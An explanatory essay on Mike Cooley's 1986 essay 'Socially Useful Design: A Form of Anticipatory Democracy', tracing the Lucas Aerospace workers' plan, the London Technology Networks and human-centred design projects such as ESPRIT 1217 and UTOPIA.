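# Mike Cooley's 1986 essay on socially useful design as anticipatory democracy

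## The essay, its author and its title phrase

*Socially Useful Design: A Form of Anticipatory Democracy* (1986) is an essay by the Irish engineer and trade unionist Mike Cooley, published in the journal *Economic and Industrial Democracy* (volume 7, number 4, pages 553–559). Cooley argues that industry wastes materials and degrades its workers, and that trade unions should pursue better products and better ways of making them. The essay belongs to a British movement for socially useful production, which means making goods chosen for the needs they meet, by methods that use workers' skill and save energy and materials. The movement began at the company where Cooley worked. It flourished briefly in the 1970s and 1980s, as Smith recounts in *Socially Useful Production* (2014).

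Cooley (1934–2020) came from Tuam, County Galway. As a schoolboy he wanted to learn metalwork and technical drawing at the local technical school, but the Christian Brothers who taught him resisted. He recalled that they could not see why a smart boy would want to work with his hands (The Irish Times, *Mike Cooley obituary*). He served an apprenticeship at the Tuam sugar factory, studied mechanical engineering in Bremen, worked in Zürich, and in 1962 joined Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, as a design engineer. He also took a doctorate in computer-aided design (Palmer, *Mike Cooley obituary*, 2020), so he was writing about his own trade when he later attacked the way firms used computers in design offices.

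At Lucas he chaired the local branch of TASS, a union for technical staff. He also sat on the Combine Committee, an unofficial body of shop stewards (elected workplace union representatives) from all the company's sites, and helped to draw up the Lucas Plan, the alternative corporate plan that the workers published in January 1976. Smith writes that the company "effectively" sacked him in 1981. Right Livelihood's *Mike Cooley* dates the dismissal to 1980 and says the company's stated reason was that he spent too much time on union business or on the concerns of society as a whole. In 1981 he received the Right Livelihood Award, sometimes called the alternative Nobel Prize, and gave the prize money to the Combine Committee.

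He then became Technology Director of the Greater London Enterprise Board, a public agency that the Greater London Council had set up to create jobs by investing in the city's industry. He still worked there when the essay came out in 1986, the year the Conservative government abolished the Council. Although he had left Lucas five years earlier, he addressed his conclusion to the unions.

### What the abstract claims

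The claims attributed to the essay here come from its four-sentence published abstract, not its full text. The reasoning behind them comes from Cooley's other writings.

Cooley opens by complaining that products and the means of making them waste energy and materials, and that the work of making them frequently reduces people to "mere machine appendages". These are separate charges, since a factory might use very little power and still drive its workers at the speed of the line. The word "frequently" leaves room for decent factories, but the abstract contains no figures on how many there are.

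Cooley then offers examples of socially useful products. These enhance skill and ingenuity, conserve energy and materials, and help people rather than "control, deskill and maim them". (About half of Lucas Aerospace's output went to military contracts, according to Smith, which may account for "maim".) The standard is demanding because Cooley applies it to products "in design, manufacture and use". Usefulness in the ordinary sense concerns only use, so a kidney dialysis machine, one of the products on the Lucas workers' list, is useful because it keeps a patient alive. By Cooley's test, the same machine would still fall short if it were built on an assembly line that required only speed from its workers.

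The essay then gives examples of "advanced human-centred production systems", meaning machines or computer systems designed to extend the operator's skill and judgement instead of replacing them. The word "advanced" rules out a simple return to handicraft. Such examples can show that these products and systems are possible, but they cannot by themselves show that firms could sell them or that enough of them would exist to change ordinary industrial work.

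Cooley's last claim is that pursuing these alternatives "constitutes a vital new role for the Trade Union Movement". He could call this role new because, Smith writes, British unions in the mid-1970s had an accepted right to a say over wages and working conditions, but companies, governments and the union mainstream did not think this right extended to product design or investment. Unions conventionally responded to automation by resisting it and then negotiating a share of the productivity gains. Cooley wanted them to take a position on what the machines should be like and what they should produce. He thought opinion was moving towards his view. In *Human Centred Systems*, written while he held the same post at the Enterprise Board, Cooley (1987) reported that major unions worldwide had shifted from "simplistic technological optimism" towards re-examining the assumptions behind new technology.

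The first three claims do not by themselves establish the fourth. Even if industry is wasteful and better alternatives exist, governments, consumers or enterprising firms might pursue those alternatives as well as unions would, or better. To show that unions should pursue them, Cooley needs a further premise, either that workers have a right to shape what they make or that they know something the other groups do not. His other writings rely heavily on workers' knowledge, and readers need three terms to follow them.

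### Skill, and who does the planning

Taylorism is Frederick Taylor's scientific management, which gives planning to managers and execution to workers. In the 1987 paper, Cooley quotes Taylor as saying that the workman "is told minutely just what he is to do" and that any improvement he makes on his instructions is fatal to success. In a café kitchen run this way, a card on the wall would fix the number of seconds for each side of a burger and the order in which the fillings go on, and Taylor would object to a cook changing that order, even for a better one.

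Deskilling means redesigning work so that it needs less skill and leaves the worker less control. Cooley's *From judgment to calculation* (2007) uses an everyday example from the BBC comedy *Little Britain*. A customer asks a bank clerk for a £2,000 loan, and the clerk types in a few figures and announces, "Computer says no." The customer asks for a smaller loan, then for a meeting with the manager, and gets the same answer each time. The job does not require the clerk to be able to judge a borrower, and a clerk with that ability would have no way to act on it.

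Tacit knowledge is know-how that people show in doing a task but cannot fully put into words. Cooley borrows the standard example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, that of a cyclist who knows how to stay upright but cannot say how. She may even have a mistaken theory of how she does it and still cycle perfectly well.

Taylor's method requires a planner to extract what the worker knows, write it down and hand it back as instructions. If some of that knowledge is tacit, the instructions will omit it, and a system built on them will lack something the worker could have supplied. Deskilling makes this worse, because people who no longer exercise a skill tend to lose it. As everyday evidence, Cooley cites the growing number of people who cannot add up a column of figures even roughly. None of this yet shows that a lathe operator is a good judge of which products society needs, because tacit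 knowledge bears most directly on how to do a job, which is different from knowing what is worth making.

Taylorism began on the shop floor, and Cooley observes in the 1987 paper that it at first gave designers more thinking to do, because planning moved to their offices. He worried that computers were now bringing Taylorism into the design office as well. His main example was HARNESS, a software package for architects. It held a stock of predetermined building elements, which the architect could arrange on a screen along a "communication route" but could not alter or add to. Cooley compared it to a sophisticated Lego set. Architects at a British Computer Society meeting reported that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years had trouble finding ordinary design work afterwards, because employers regarded them as deskilled. This is hearsay about employers' opinions and does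 not measure what the architects could do. Cooley called for research to establish whether the fault lay in the methods of computer-aided design or only in how firms used it.

Cooley took his best-known image, the architect and the bee, from Karl Marx. In *Capital* Marx remarks that a bee building its cells puts many an architect to shame, but that even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, imagines the building before constructing it. Cooley named his first book *Architect or Bee?* (1980) after the passage, and in 1987 he wrote that systems such as HARNESS "reduce architects to bee-like behaviour", leaving them to do the work without the imagining. Palmer, who worked with Cooley at the Enterprise Board, remembers that he often pointed out that the builders of the great medieval cathedrals had been their own architects.

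Cooley's argument does not depend on the facts about bees. However, the image hides the imagination that remains in work under Taylorism, where a manager, a systems designer or a software developer still pictures the product before it exists. Cooley objects that this person is so seldom the one who will do the work, and his objection concerns the distribution of power as much as the dignity of labour.

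### "Anticipatory democracy" before 1986

Cooley does not define "anticipatory democracy" in the abstract, though the phrase already had a history. Apart from the title, the abstract does not contain the words "democracy", "participation" or "future".

The phrase "anticipatory democracy" goes back to the American writer Alvin Toffler, who used it for the public's participation in decisions about the future before events settle them. In *Future Shock* (1970), a bestseller about the strain of rapid change, Toffler complained that governments set long-range goals from the top. President Eisenhower had appointed a commission of notables, whose report had no effect that Toffler could detect, and President Nixon had turned to a small technical staff in the White House. Toffler objected largely on practical grounds, arguing that planners at the top get too little information from the people whose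 cooperation they need, and that in a tightly connected society any group they ignore can bring the whole to a halt. Goals set without the people affected would therefore become harder and harder to carry out.

Toffler's remedy was the "social future assembly". Ordinary people would serve for a few days or weeks, much as jurors do, and say what kind of world they wanted in ten, twenty or thirty years. Technical staff would estimate the costs of the options, and simulation games would help participants find out what they valued. The assemblies would only advise elected politicians. Toffler thought that trade unions might sponsor some of them, and one of his examples is quite close to Cooley's subject: an assembly of steelworkers, unionists and executives discussing goals for automation and for the improvement of work itself.

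In the mid-1970s Toffler asked the political scientist Clement Bezold to collect the experiments then under way, which led to Bezold's book *Anticipatory Democracy* (1978). Toffler's introduction comes closest to giving an official definition, "a process for combining citizen participation with future consciousness". Most of the cases were American public programmes. Bezold's *Anticipatory Democracy Revisited* (2006) looks back on several of them, and their record is mixed. Goals for Georgia, which Jimmy Carter began as governor, did little to involve the public beyond community leaders. Goals for Dallas drew mainly on the city's better-off residents.

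Bezold rates Alternatives for Washington, a programme that began in Washington State in 1974, much higher. More than 60,000 people took part through surveys, focus groups and local meetings. They produced eleven alternative futures, voted on them, and then did the harder work of ranking budget priorities. The next governor told her administration to ignore the exercise, but about 80 per cent of the recommendations were in place five years after the programme ended, according to a tally a state legislator requested from the budget office. Bezold credits the public understanding the programme had built. He may be right, but he was a leading promoter of such programmes, and the tally cannot show how many measures the state would have adopted anyway.

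Participants in all these programmes talk, vote and rank, and finally hand over a statement of preferences. Bezold (2010), in *Anticipatory Democracy and Aspirational Futures*, accordingly describes anticipatory democracy as a collection of tools with which the public can steer legislation more effectively. Cooley, by contrast, writes about the design of products and production systems, and his participants make things. In a passage from *Architect or Bee?* that Smith quotes, he says that ordinary people can question the direction of technology and "demonstrate in a practical way some of the alternatives". The Lucas workers and their allies, for example, built a prototype bus that ran on both roads and rails, whereas a citizen in Washington State could vote for the state to have better public transport in the year 2000.

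Toffler and Cooley also differed in their politics. Toffler had no patience with radicals who traced every problem to the pursuit of profit, while Cooley, who drew on Marx, was much closer to them. Their approaches share a limit, however, because a company can ignore a prototype just as a legislature can ignore an assembly's resolution.

The phrase "anticipatory democracy" had been in print for sixteen years by 1986. Cooley may have taken it from Toffler, from Bezold's collection or from general conversation; the abstract does not indicate which. His meaning also has to be inferred. The reading that best fits both his title and his abstract is that people who will work with or use a technology should help design it before anyone imposes it on them. On this reading, "democracy" refers to their part in the design and "anticipatory" to its timing.

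Much of Cooley's argument depends on timing. He begins the 1987 paper with a warning from Norbert Wiener, one of the founders of cybernetics, that human criticism of machines "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". By the time a new machine tool reaches the shop floor, the firm has paid for it and its designers have decided how much to leave to the operator. Workers can still bargain over pay and staffing, as unions had long done, but they have largely lost the chance to ask for a different machine.

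## The Lucas Aerospace plan and the London workshops that followed

The Lucas stewards first tackled this problem of timing in 1974, when the Combine Committee set up a Science and Technology Advisory Service. The service used the workforce's own experts to examine new machines and processes before management installed them. Elliott (1977), in *The Lucas Aerospace Workers' Campaign*, judged this approach successful in places but essentially defensive. Management still took the initiative, and the service offered little protection against redundancy. David Elliott, a physicist at the Open University, was an unpaid technical adviser to the committee, so he knew the campaign from the inside and wanted it to succeed.

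The pressing threat to workers at Lucas Aerospace was redundancy. The company had 18,000 workers in 1970 and about 13,000 by 1974, while its parent company, Lucas Industries, was putting its major new investment overseas. The stewards also expected the Labour government to cut defence spending, and they could hardly object because almost all their unions supported such cuts as national policy. An ordinary campaign to save jobs would have meant asking for more military orders.

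The committee was well placed to look for an alternative. It linked 17 sites and 13 unions, gave each site one vote, and brought engineers and draughtsmen together with machine operators. Smith writes that when management locked out the Burnley workers over pay in 1972, the workers occupied the factory and won with the help of action at other sites. But the company did not recognise the committee as a negotiating body and bargained formally only with the separate unions. This later gave both management and ministers a reason not to deal with the people who had written the plan.

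### How the workers made the plan

In November 1974 a delegation from the committee met Tony Benn, the industry minister, to ask him to nationalise Lucas Aerospace along with the rest of the industry. The government soon dismissed the idea. Benn warned the stewards that more aerospace and military projects might be cancelled, and suggested they consider alternative products. He favoured "planning agreements", under which a company would discuss its long-term plans with the government and the unions and receive tax concessions and grants in return. The company would normally write the plan, but the stewards decided to write their own.

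Ernie Scarbrow, the committee's secretary, began by writing to 180 universities, institutions, unions and other likely sympathisers (Elliott says 150) to ask for help, and received three useful replies. Elliott proposed products for renewable energy and energy saving. Meredith Thring of Queen Mary College proposed "telechiric" devices, machines that a skilled person operates from a distance. Richard Fletcher of North East London Polytechnic proposed a vehicle that could run on both roads and railways. The plan included all three ideas.

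The stewards then took a questionnaire round their own factories, asking what equipment and skills each plant had and what its workers thought they could make. The answers covered training and the way managers organised the work as well as products. Each site set up a project team. The committee sent the teams technical reviews of fields such as energy, transport and medicine, and it approached possible customers, community groups and trades councils (local federations of unions) to find out what people needed. In a Commons debate in February 1979, recorded under *Lucas Aerospace* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the Labour MP Bob Cryer said that about half a dozen ideas had come from academics and over 150 from the factories. The comparison is a little unfair to the academics, whose jobs were not at stake.

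After about a year's work, the committee had designs for more than 150 products. They filled six volumes of about 200 pages each according to Smith, or five volumes according to Elliott. The committee published the plan in January 1976. The proposals included heat pumps, solar collectors, kidney machines and a car with a small petrol engine that would run at constant speed to charge the batteries that drove the car. The plan also proposed telechiric (remotely operated) machines that would let oil-rig workers do underwater maintenance without diving.

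Some of the proposals were for existing products that too few people had. One was the retarder, an electromagnetic brake on a coach's drive shaft that slows the vehicle without overheating the ordinary brakes. The stewards pointed to a 1975 coach crash in Yorkshire that killed 32 people, and estimated that only a tenth of Britain's 75,000 buses and coaches had retarders.

The volumes also contained market analyses and proposals for reorganising work. Shop-floor workers and technical staff would form joint teams on more equal terms, and if orders ran short, workers would retrain instead of losing their jobs. In the Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee's *Corporate Plan* (1976), the stewards said they wanted to protect their members' right to work and to include products "socially useful to the community at large". These aims could conflict, since a useful product might not be profitable.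 Elliott reports that roughly half the proposals looked profitable, and that the stewards feared the company would take those and leave the rest. They therefore showed management only an outline with twelve products, chosen so that no single site could make them alone.

Lucas was a favourable place to draw up such a plan because its workers made small batches of complicated equipment, and fitters and machinists already worked with design engineers on new products. Smith notes that people on mass-production lines, or in small firms with weaker unions, would have found this much harder. The plan is therefore good evidence of what skilled aerospace workers could design, but weaker evidence about workers in general.

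Users had a smaller part in it. In 1978 Mike George, who worked at a research centre that the committee founded, set out the movement's principles, which included designing and making medical equipment in direct contact with medical staff and patients. Smith quotes this as an aim. Elliott describes a more limited consultation, in which the stewards asked outside groups about their needs and then designed the products themselves. He concedes that the stewards could hardly have produced a representative assessment of what society needed. A Burnley worker reportedly said that people knew a socially useful product when they saw one. Feminists in the movement thought a mostly male engineering workforce was likely to think of manufactured goods and overlook unpaid services in the home.

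### The road-rail bus

Fletcher's proposal was developed further than most. Conventional railways need nearly level track, which is expensive to build in hilly country. A light vehicle on rubber tyres could climb steeper slopes and also leave the rails and continue by road, so the stewards thought it would be particularly useful in developing countries. Workers built a prototype using what Smith calls "borrowed" company time and equipment. Development continued at Fletcher's polytechnic, where the Combine Committee opened the Centre for Alternative Industrial and Technological Systems (CAITS) in October 1977 with money from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation.

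The campaigners soon also drove the bus to factories and shopping centres around the country with other prototypes, including electric bicycles and small wind turbines, and asked visitors what they would like to see made. A photograph in Coach and Bus Week shows the bus on the West Somerset Railway in July 1980.

Nobody in Britain put the bus into production. It needed a public-sector buyer, but the government was opening transport to the market and cutting the direct links between manufacturers and such buyers. There was some interest in Germany, and two Japanese companies were testing a similar vehicle in 2008. Smith thinks the usefulness of the bus was itself open to question. The prototype showed that the workers and their allies could build and run such a vehicle, but a roadshow could not establish whether a transport authority could have operated it more cheaply than an ordinary bus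 and an ordinary train.

### Why nobody carried the plan out

Lucas management replied in April 1976 that it intended to concentrate on aerospace and defence, which it considered the surest source of jobs. It rejected the suggestion that its existing products lacked social value, arguing that people needed civil aircraft for business and pleasure and that the country needed military aircraft for defence. This was a shrewd answer, because the plan had left the meaning of "socially useful" largely to intuition. The company offered to discuss some of the ideas with elected representatives at each site, but the stewards saw this as an attempt to divide them.

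Local managers at Burnley were more receptive. After more than 200 Lucas workers met there in July 1976, the managers agreed to look into heat pumps, and in January 1977 they approved work on two gas-powered prototypes, which were later tested in council houses in Milton Keynes. Full production would have required other sites and therefore the consent of central management.

Ministers praised the plan but did not press it. In May 1978, Gerald Kaufman, a minister at the Department of Industry, told MPs that the proposals were "very constructive", but that the proper negotiating body was the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, which would resent ministers bypassing it (Hansard, 1978). In July, he said that the government would welcome a planning agreement with Lucas but that the workers' plan was a matter for the unions and the company (Hansard, 1978). He also took credit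 for getting the committee's representatives into talks with management for the first time. Cryer was more critical, recalling that management took three years to discuss the plan itself with the stewards, and then did so in a television studio.

Kaufman did have difficulty with the unions. The general secretary of TASS, Cooley's own union, sent its offices a circular saying that the plan was not union policy. Other union leaders disliked a committee that cut across their lines of authority. But TASS negotiators had asked Lucas in 1976 how much it would spend on the alternative products, and a statement for the Transport and General Workers' Union conference in 1977 recommended that stewards elsewhere follow the Lucas example.

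Meanwhile the government was paying to reshape the company. By 1978 it had offered Lucas about £8 million in grants and new factories for Liverpool and Bradford, and the industry minister Les Huckfield admitted in the 1979 debate that there would still be a net loss of jobs. When Cryer asked whether officials had consulted the stewards, Huckfield replied that such discussions were normally confidential. The government, the company and the unions finally met that February and made little progress. The Conservatives won the general election a few months later.

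An earlier dispute helps show what the stewards lacked. In 1975 Lucas wanted to stop making ball screws, which are precision parts for controlling machinery, for customers outside aerospace. This would have eliminated 480 jobs in Hemel Hempstead. The stewards argued in a 40-page market study that demand was growing. They also banned overtime and threatened to occupy the works and keep it running. Management reversed its decision and nobody lost their job.

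There the company already had the product, the machinery and the customers. The 1976 plan needed new investment, and an overtime ban is much better suited to stopping a closure than to making a board invest in heat pumps. Doyle, in *A Fight for Useful Work*, blames the stewards for turning to Labour politicians and union officials after the rejection instead of relying on industrial action as before. This is only partly fair, because the workers still used industrial action to protect jobs, although they did not manage to gain control over products with it. When Lucas announced 1,100 redundancies in February 1977, they banned overtime and refused to move certain parts, and no redundancies had followed by that November.

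The stewards had shown that a workforce could come up with alternative products and specify them in detail. They had no authority over investment, and they had said in the plan that progress would be "minimal" while profits came first. They also had not shown that most of the products would sell. The Conservative MP Norman Tebbit asked Kaufman in 1978 whether he really thought the directors were perversely throwing away good business. Many on the committee did think so, and believed the directors would sooner give up profitable ideas than the right to choose what to make. A feasibility study might have tested both views. Sydney Tierney, a Birmingham MP, told the Commons in 1979 that he and his colleagues had suggested one three and a half years earlier.

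### The Technology Networks

London offered part of what the Lucas workers had lacked, a public authority with money to invest. *Technology Networks for Socially Useful Production* recounts that Labour won the Greater London Council in 1981, with unemployment approaching one worker in eight. In its manifesto, the party had cited the Lucas stewards and promised finance and premises for groups that wanted to follow their example. The new Enterprise Board, where Cooley ran the technology side, had a budget of £32 million a year. It put £4 million into five Technology Networks, workshops where residents and engineers could develop products together.

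Two of the five networks served districts in the south-east and north-east of the city, and the other three specialised in energy, transport and new technology. Anyone could walk into the workshops, use the machine tools and get help from technical staff. Representatives of local communities, unions, tenants' groups and colleges governed the workshops. The organisers kept them away from polytechnic campuses because they thought a campus would put people off.

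The networks' designs went into a shared "product bank". The networks intended to patent their inventions and let working people use them for socially useful purposes. Profit-making firms would pay royalties under non-exclusive licences, and this income would help to run the workshops. The networks developed an easy-to-use electronic heating controller that was quite successful, and some of their toys for schools were manufactured locally. An electric bicycle found investors in Germany and Italy.

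The scheme had trouble getting its prototypes into production. Network engineers designed and fitted new controllers that improved the energy performance of the refrigerators at County Hall, the Council's headquarters. The manufacturers did not want to adopt them because the design reduced the need for lucrative maintenance contracts. Other prototypes lacked capital. The Enterprise Board could pay for a prototype but often not for a production line, and private lenders were either uninterested or unwilling to see the factory built in London.

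The energy network's staff found that Londoners in cold homes needed money and political backing, not a new invention, because insulation and efficient heating already existed. The network therefore turned to energy audits, advice and a "Right to Warmth" campaign. Tenants already knew that their flats were damp and expensive to heat. The network's measurements gave them evidence that public authorities would accept, and the tenants' associations supplied the pressure to win funds for repairs. Smith thinks the technical staff could not have got their improvements installed without that pressure. Of all the networks' activities, this comes closest to users deciding what engineers should work on, though they mostly chose something other than a new product.

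The Enterprise Board and many network staff disagreed about what the workshops were for. The Board worried that the money would run out before the networks had anything to sell, and wanted them to concentrate on products and commercial skills. These staff thought that going out to meet local people was the real work and that good products would come from it later. A workshop that sold nothing would always depend on the Council, but one that hurried to market would mostly serve people who already knew how to design things.

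Open workshops still did not attract everyone. Pam Linn, who worked at the south-east London network, complained that the Board's appointees had hired many experienced trade-union men whose language and bureaucratic habits put off even technically qualified women. Another network set up a women's co-operative to address the bias in microelectronics. People also needed time and energy after work to take part. Linn described an unemployed inventor facing the executives of a large manufacturer that he suspected of copying his safety light. A workshop could help him build the light, but it could do little about the imbalance of power between him and the manufacturer.

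The networks had only a few years to work on these problems before the Council's abolition in 1986. Some workshops carried on with less public money and had to earn income by training people or serving private firms. One offshoot, the Technology Exchange, matched designs with companies looking for new products. It had support from the European Community and a United Nations agency, and lasted until 2002. Brian Padgett, who worked there, thought the Lucas workers' mistake had been to offer a wide range of ideas to a single unsympathetic company. The Exchange could offer each design to many companies, but it let them choose and so gave up the claim that workers should have a say in the choice.

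### Did the movement fail?

Many on the left had already judged the Lucas Plan before the London workshops opened. Albury (1979), in *Alternative plans and revolutionary strategy*, argued from a revolutionary socialist position that the plan had failed at its main task, saving jobs. When Lucas threatened 2,000 jobs on Merseyside in 1978, 1,500 were lost, and government investment, not alternative products, saved the rest. He also wrote that manual and clerical workers had almost no part in drawing up such plans, and that the plans flattered engineers' professional pride and drew militants away from the struggle over pay and conditions.

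Albury's point about jobs is hard to answer. His claim about participation is too strong for Lucas, given the questionnaire, the site teams and the Burnley meeting. However, Elliott does report that some manual workers on five sites joined a breakaway committee in 1977, with the company's encouragement. The charge of diversion is the weakest. Albury's evidence includes a single steward at another firm who had given up union work for evening classes in alternative technology. He also concedes that the Lucas committee declined much as other stewards' committees did, including those that never wrote a plan, so it is difficult to blame the plan.

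Smith agrees that the movement failed to redirect industry or build markets for its products, and he attributes this chiefly to Thatcherism. Thatcherism explains the end of the Technology Networks better than it explains the failure of the Lucas Plan, because management rejected the plan in 1976 and Labour stayed in office until 1979.

Smith nevertheless argues that the movement's lasting product was the idea that people can choose the direction of technology and that the public should share in that choice, along with practical ways of involving them. The plan's products are weak evidence of its influence. Heat pumps and hybrid cars are now common, but Huckfield told the Commons in 1979 that government departments were already working in many of the plan's fields, and he would not credit the plan for all of that work. Smith has better evidence of influence on methods. Pelle Ehn, who co-ordinated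 a Scandinavian project in which workers helped to design computer systems, wrote in 1988 that the Lucas workers had especially influenced his tradition. Some scholars of technology also regard the plan as a formative inspiration.

This influence is real but narrower than the stewards wanted. Smith himself reports that firms adopted the techniques for consulting users, which made their products easier to use and sell, but not the demand for a say over investment. They could do this without giving up any control over what they made.

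## How design is supposed to work as democracy

A firm can consult its workers without sharing any control with them, so Cooley needs an argument for going further. The 1986 abstract does not contain one. His other writings do, chiefly *Human Centred Systems* and *Architect or Bee?*, though he does not set it out in numbered steps:

1. The design of a machine largely settles who will exercise skill and who will control the work.
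2. For many jobs, engineers could build more than one technically sound machine.
3. Workers and users know things about the job that designers do not, and they cannot put all of it into words.
4. Once a firm has installed a machine, criticism comes too late to change it much.
5. Workers and users should therefore take part while the design is still open, and should try out prototypes so that they can judge by doing.

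The first four are claims of fact, so the conclusion still needs a premise about rights or authority.

### One part, two ways to program a lathe

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. This work, called turning, was a skilled trade long before engineers fitted lathes with numerical control, which moves the tool according to instructions on a tape. Cooley compares two ways of preparing those instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that the part is a steel pin with a shoulder halfway along it.

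In symbolic part programming, a programmer working away from the machine decides how to cut the pin and in what order. The programmer then names the pin's points, lines and surfaces and writes commands to move the tool along them. The language has a limited vocabulary, so whoever wrote it has already decided which motions are easy to specify. A computer converts the commands into a tape. The machinist loads the metal, runs the tape and watches. If she hears the tool vibrating, she may know what is wrong, but the programmer has to fix it.

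Cooley objects that this method tries to build into the machine the intelligence a skilled worker would have used. He cites a 1979 report in the magazine *American Machinist* that the ideal operators for such equipment were people with a learning disability. The report mentioned a mental age of 12.

David Gossard worked out the other method, analogic part programming, in a 1975 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A display shows the machinist the whole working area, including the metal, the fixtures that hold it and the cutting tool. She decides where to start and how much to take off, then turns a crank or moves a joystick to guide the tool on the screen. The read-out is precise enough for the real cut, and she sees the pin take shape. Her movements become the lathe's instructions. She needs no programming language, and she now makes the decisions about method that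 the programmer made in the office.

Someone other than the machinist still decides the pin's dimensions, how many the firm needs and what the pins are for. Analogic programming gives the machinist control over how to make a thing, which is only half of what Cooley means by socially useful production.

The comparison supports Cooley's claim that design distributes control. It is weaker evidence that the alternative is technically sound, because he gives no figures for speed, accuracy or cost. He reports that large corporations and funding bodies showed no enthusiasm for the method and calls this "an entirely political judgement rather than a technological one", but he cannot know that without a cost comparison. Later developments gave his technical claim some support. Smith describes how programming in central offices could be inflexible and slow to respond to customers, and how later machine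 tools let shop-floor teams do some of it themselves, though management still set the targets. But if firms adopted shop-floor programming for commercial reasons, their earlier reluctance may have been commercial too.

### Architects and control engineers

HARNESS, the architects' package, divides decisions much as the tape does. The people who wrote it decide what parts a building can consist of, and the architect decides only how to arrange them.

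Software of this kind can also contain judgements about whose needs matter. Rader and Wingert (1981), in *Computer Aided Design in Great Britain and the Federal Republic of Germany*, interviewed Bob Kenyon, who had worked on a program for planning hospitals. It placed rooms according to the expected traffic between them, so somebody had to decide how much a doctor's journey counted compared with a patient's, a porter's or a nurse's. Kenyon said that in many such programs users had no access to the underlying assumptions. His own team had at least made the weights adjustable.

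Advocates of computer-aided design replied that the machine would take over the routine work and free the designer for the creative part. Cooley thinks nobody can split design like this, because nobody can say in advance when during the calculations the designer will need to make a judgement. He adds that the computer produces data so fast that the designer wears out. He writes that experiments show an engineer's design efficiency at a screen falling by 30–40 per cent in the first hour and 70–80 per cent in the second.

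Those figures need checking against their source before anyone relies on them. Cooley cites A. Bernholz, in the proceedings of a 1973 conference in Eindhoven, but does not say how many engineers took part, what they were designing, how efficiency was measured, or whether engineers at drawing boards tired as well. If both falls are measured from the starting level, the engineer is working at 30 per cent of that level or less in the second hour, and it is hard to see why any firm would have bought the equipment. At best, the figures apply only to the screens of 1973.

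Howard Rosenbrock, an engineer in Manchester, had a working alternative in his own field. Control engineers design the mechanisms that keep a process steady, as a thermostat does for a room. He complained that most research in the field aimed at software that would take a problem typed in by an operator and return the solution by algorithm. Rosenbrock did not believe that a single best solution existed. His software instead did the analysis and drew a set of curves, the inverse Nyquist array. From these an experienced designer could read whether a system was stable, how large its margin of stability was, how fast it responded and how to improve it. The designer then decided what counted as satisfactory and what to try next.

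Rader and Wingert report that Rosenbrock wrote in 1979 that the software was in widespread use. Even coming from the software's inventor, this is better evidence than the lathe that a design can do the job and keep the skilled person in charge. Like the systems Cooley dislikes, Rosenbrock's divides the work, giving calculation to the computer and judgement to the engineer. But his lets the engineer decide when to move from one to the other, so Cooley's objection must be to taking that decision away from the engineer.

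Rader and Wingert concluded that nobody had proved that computer-aided design must always deskill people. Cooley can accept this, because he needs only the weaker claim that some designs deskill people and others need not.

### Why early, and why with prototypes

Rosenbrock compared the way engineers lose sight of their alternatives to a climb he made during the Second World War. He went up through the Lushai Hills, near the border of India and Burma, by wading up streams, and had to choose a branch wherever two met. For a while he could go back and take the other branch, but soon that would have lost too much time. Looking down in the evening, he could easily think that the right-hand branch had always been the only way up, although the left might have led somewhere just as high and more fertile. A firm that has spent ten years on tape-driven lathes is in a similar position. Its managers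 can see how far they have come, but nobody has developed the alternative for them to compare it with.

In this approach, designers ask workers early. They also use prototypes, because people cannot write down everything they know. An experiment at Strathclyde University in Glasgow illustrates the difficulty. ABACUS, a research group there, wrote a program called PARTIAL for laying out buildings on a screen, and asked nursery school headteachers to design nursery schools with it. Independent experts judged the layouts that the headteachers produced in groups to be as good as professional architects' plans. The headteachers judged size by comparison, wanting a room "larger than" one they knew, but the program hindered them by requiring a figure in square metres before they could draw anything.

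The headteachers were well educated, knew nursery schools thoroughly and were designing a hypothetical building, so the result may not carry over to people with less experience of what they are designing. The result is also awkward for Cooley. Tom Maver, a professor in the ABACUS group, argued in 1976 that architects should work towards a state in which nobody needed their profession as it then was. He presented Cooley as defending the designer's status against the user's say. Rader and Wingert thought each man would probably accept the other's aim, which may well be true. But when the headteacher decides the layout, the architect no longer does, and the phrase "workers and users" hides this.

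### Two attempts to build it

In 1986 Cooley and his allies won European funding to try the idea in factories. Their Project 1217 was part of ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology. Cooley says it had nine partners in three countries and £3.8 million over three years. The Greater London Enterprise Board coordinated the work. Danish teams took on the software for designing parts, German teams the software for planning production, and British teams the software for running the machines.

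Murphy (1989), in *The ESPRIT Project*, describes the aim as components that combine the best use of human skill with leading-edge computerised manufacturing. Cooley had put it more strongly, saying that workers would "dominate the machine" and that their subjective judgements would count as valid scientific knowledge.

The teams built a prototype for firms that make goods in small and medium batches, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. It ran on personal computers linked across the factory, and the teams wrote new software only where they could not use existing packages. They demonstrated a group of lathes with loading equipment and a shared controller at Rolls-Royce's Leavesden plant. At the Selectro factory near Portsmouth they applied the same principles to a small group of machines making electrical connectors, and in Bremen they showed software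 for basic scheduling on the shop floor. Another program let people sketch a design by hand, discuss it, and then send it to the computer-aided design system.

Six of the organisations involved expected to sell products and services based on this work during 1990. But according to van den Besselaar's *Democracy & Technological Change* (1998), the new ideas did not spread. CORDIS records that the teams found areas where human skill worked better than conventional automation, but gives no measurements. Smith adds that the original hope of industrial democracy faded as a more commercial way of thinking took over. The demonstrations CORDIS describes concerned how to run a factory and left open what it should make, so a lathe operator could use a great deal of judgement and still be making parts for a bomber.

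Sweden's UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to 1986, began with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, which wanted computer tools for making up newspaper pages and processing pictures that would keep its members' skills in use. About fifteen graphic workers and researchers took part, and two Swedish public bodies provided most of the money (Lundin, 2011, *Designing Democracy*).

Because much of the equipment did not yet exist, the team made wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer, paper menus and slides of successive screens to stand in for it. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, who took part in the project, report in *Co-operative Design* that the graphic workers laid out pages with these and worked out their requirements as they went. In 1983 the team published specifications that unions could use in bargaining over new equipment. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* then tried out the picture system in real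 production.

Conditions in Sweden were about as favourable as the UTOPIA project could have had. The country had strong unions, a stable social democratic government and, van den Besselaar notes, legislation that made employers use the most human-centred technology available. The first installation still went wrong because the graphic workers and the journalists had different interests and different unions. The equipment maker also could not afford to produce and market the UTOPIA tools alongside its mainstream ones.

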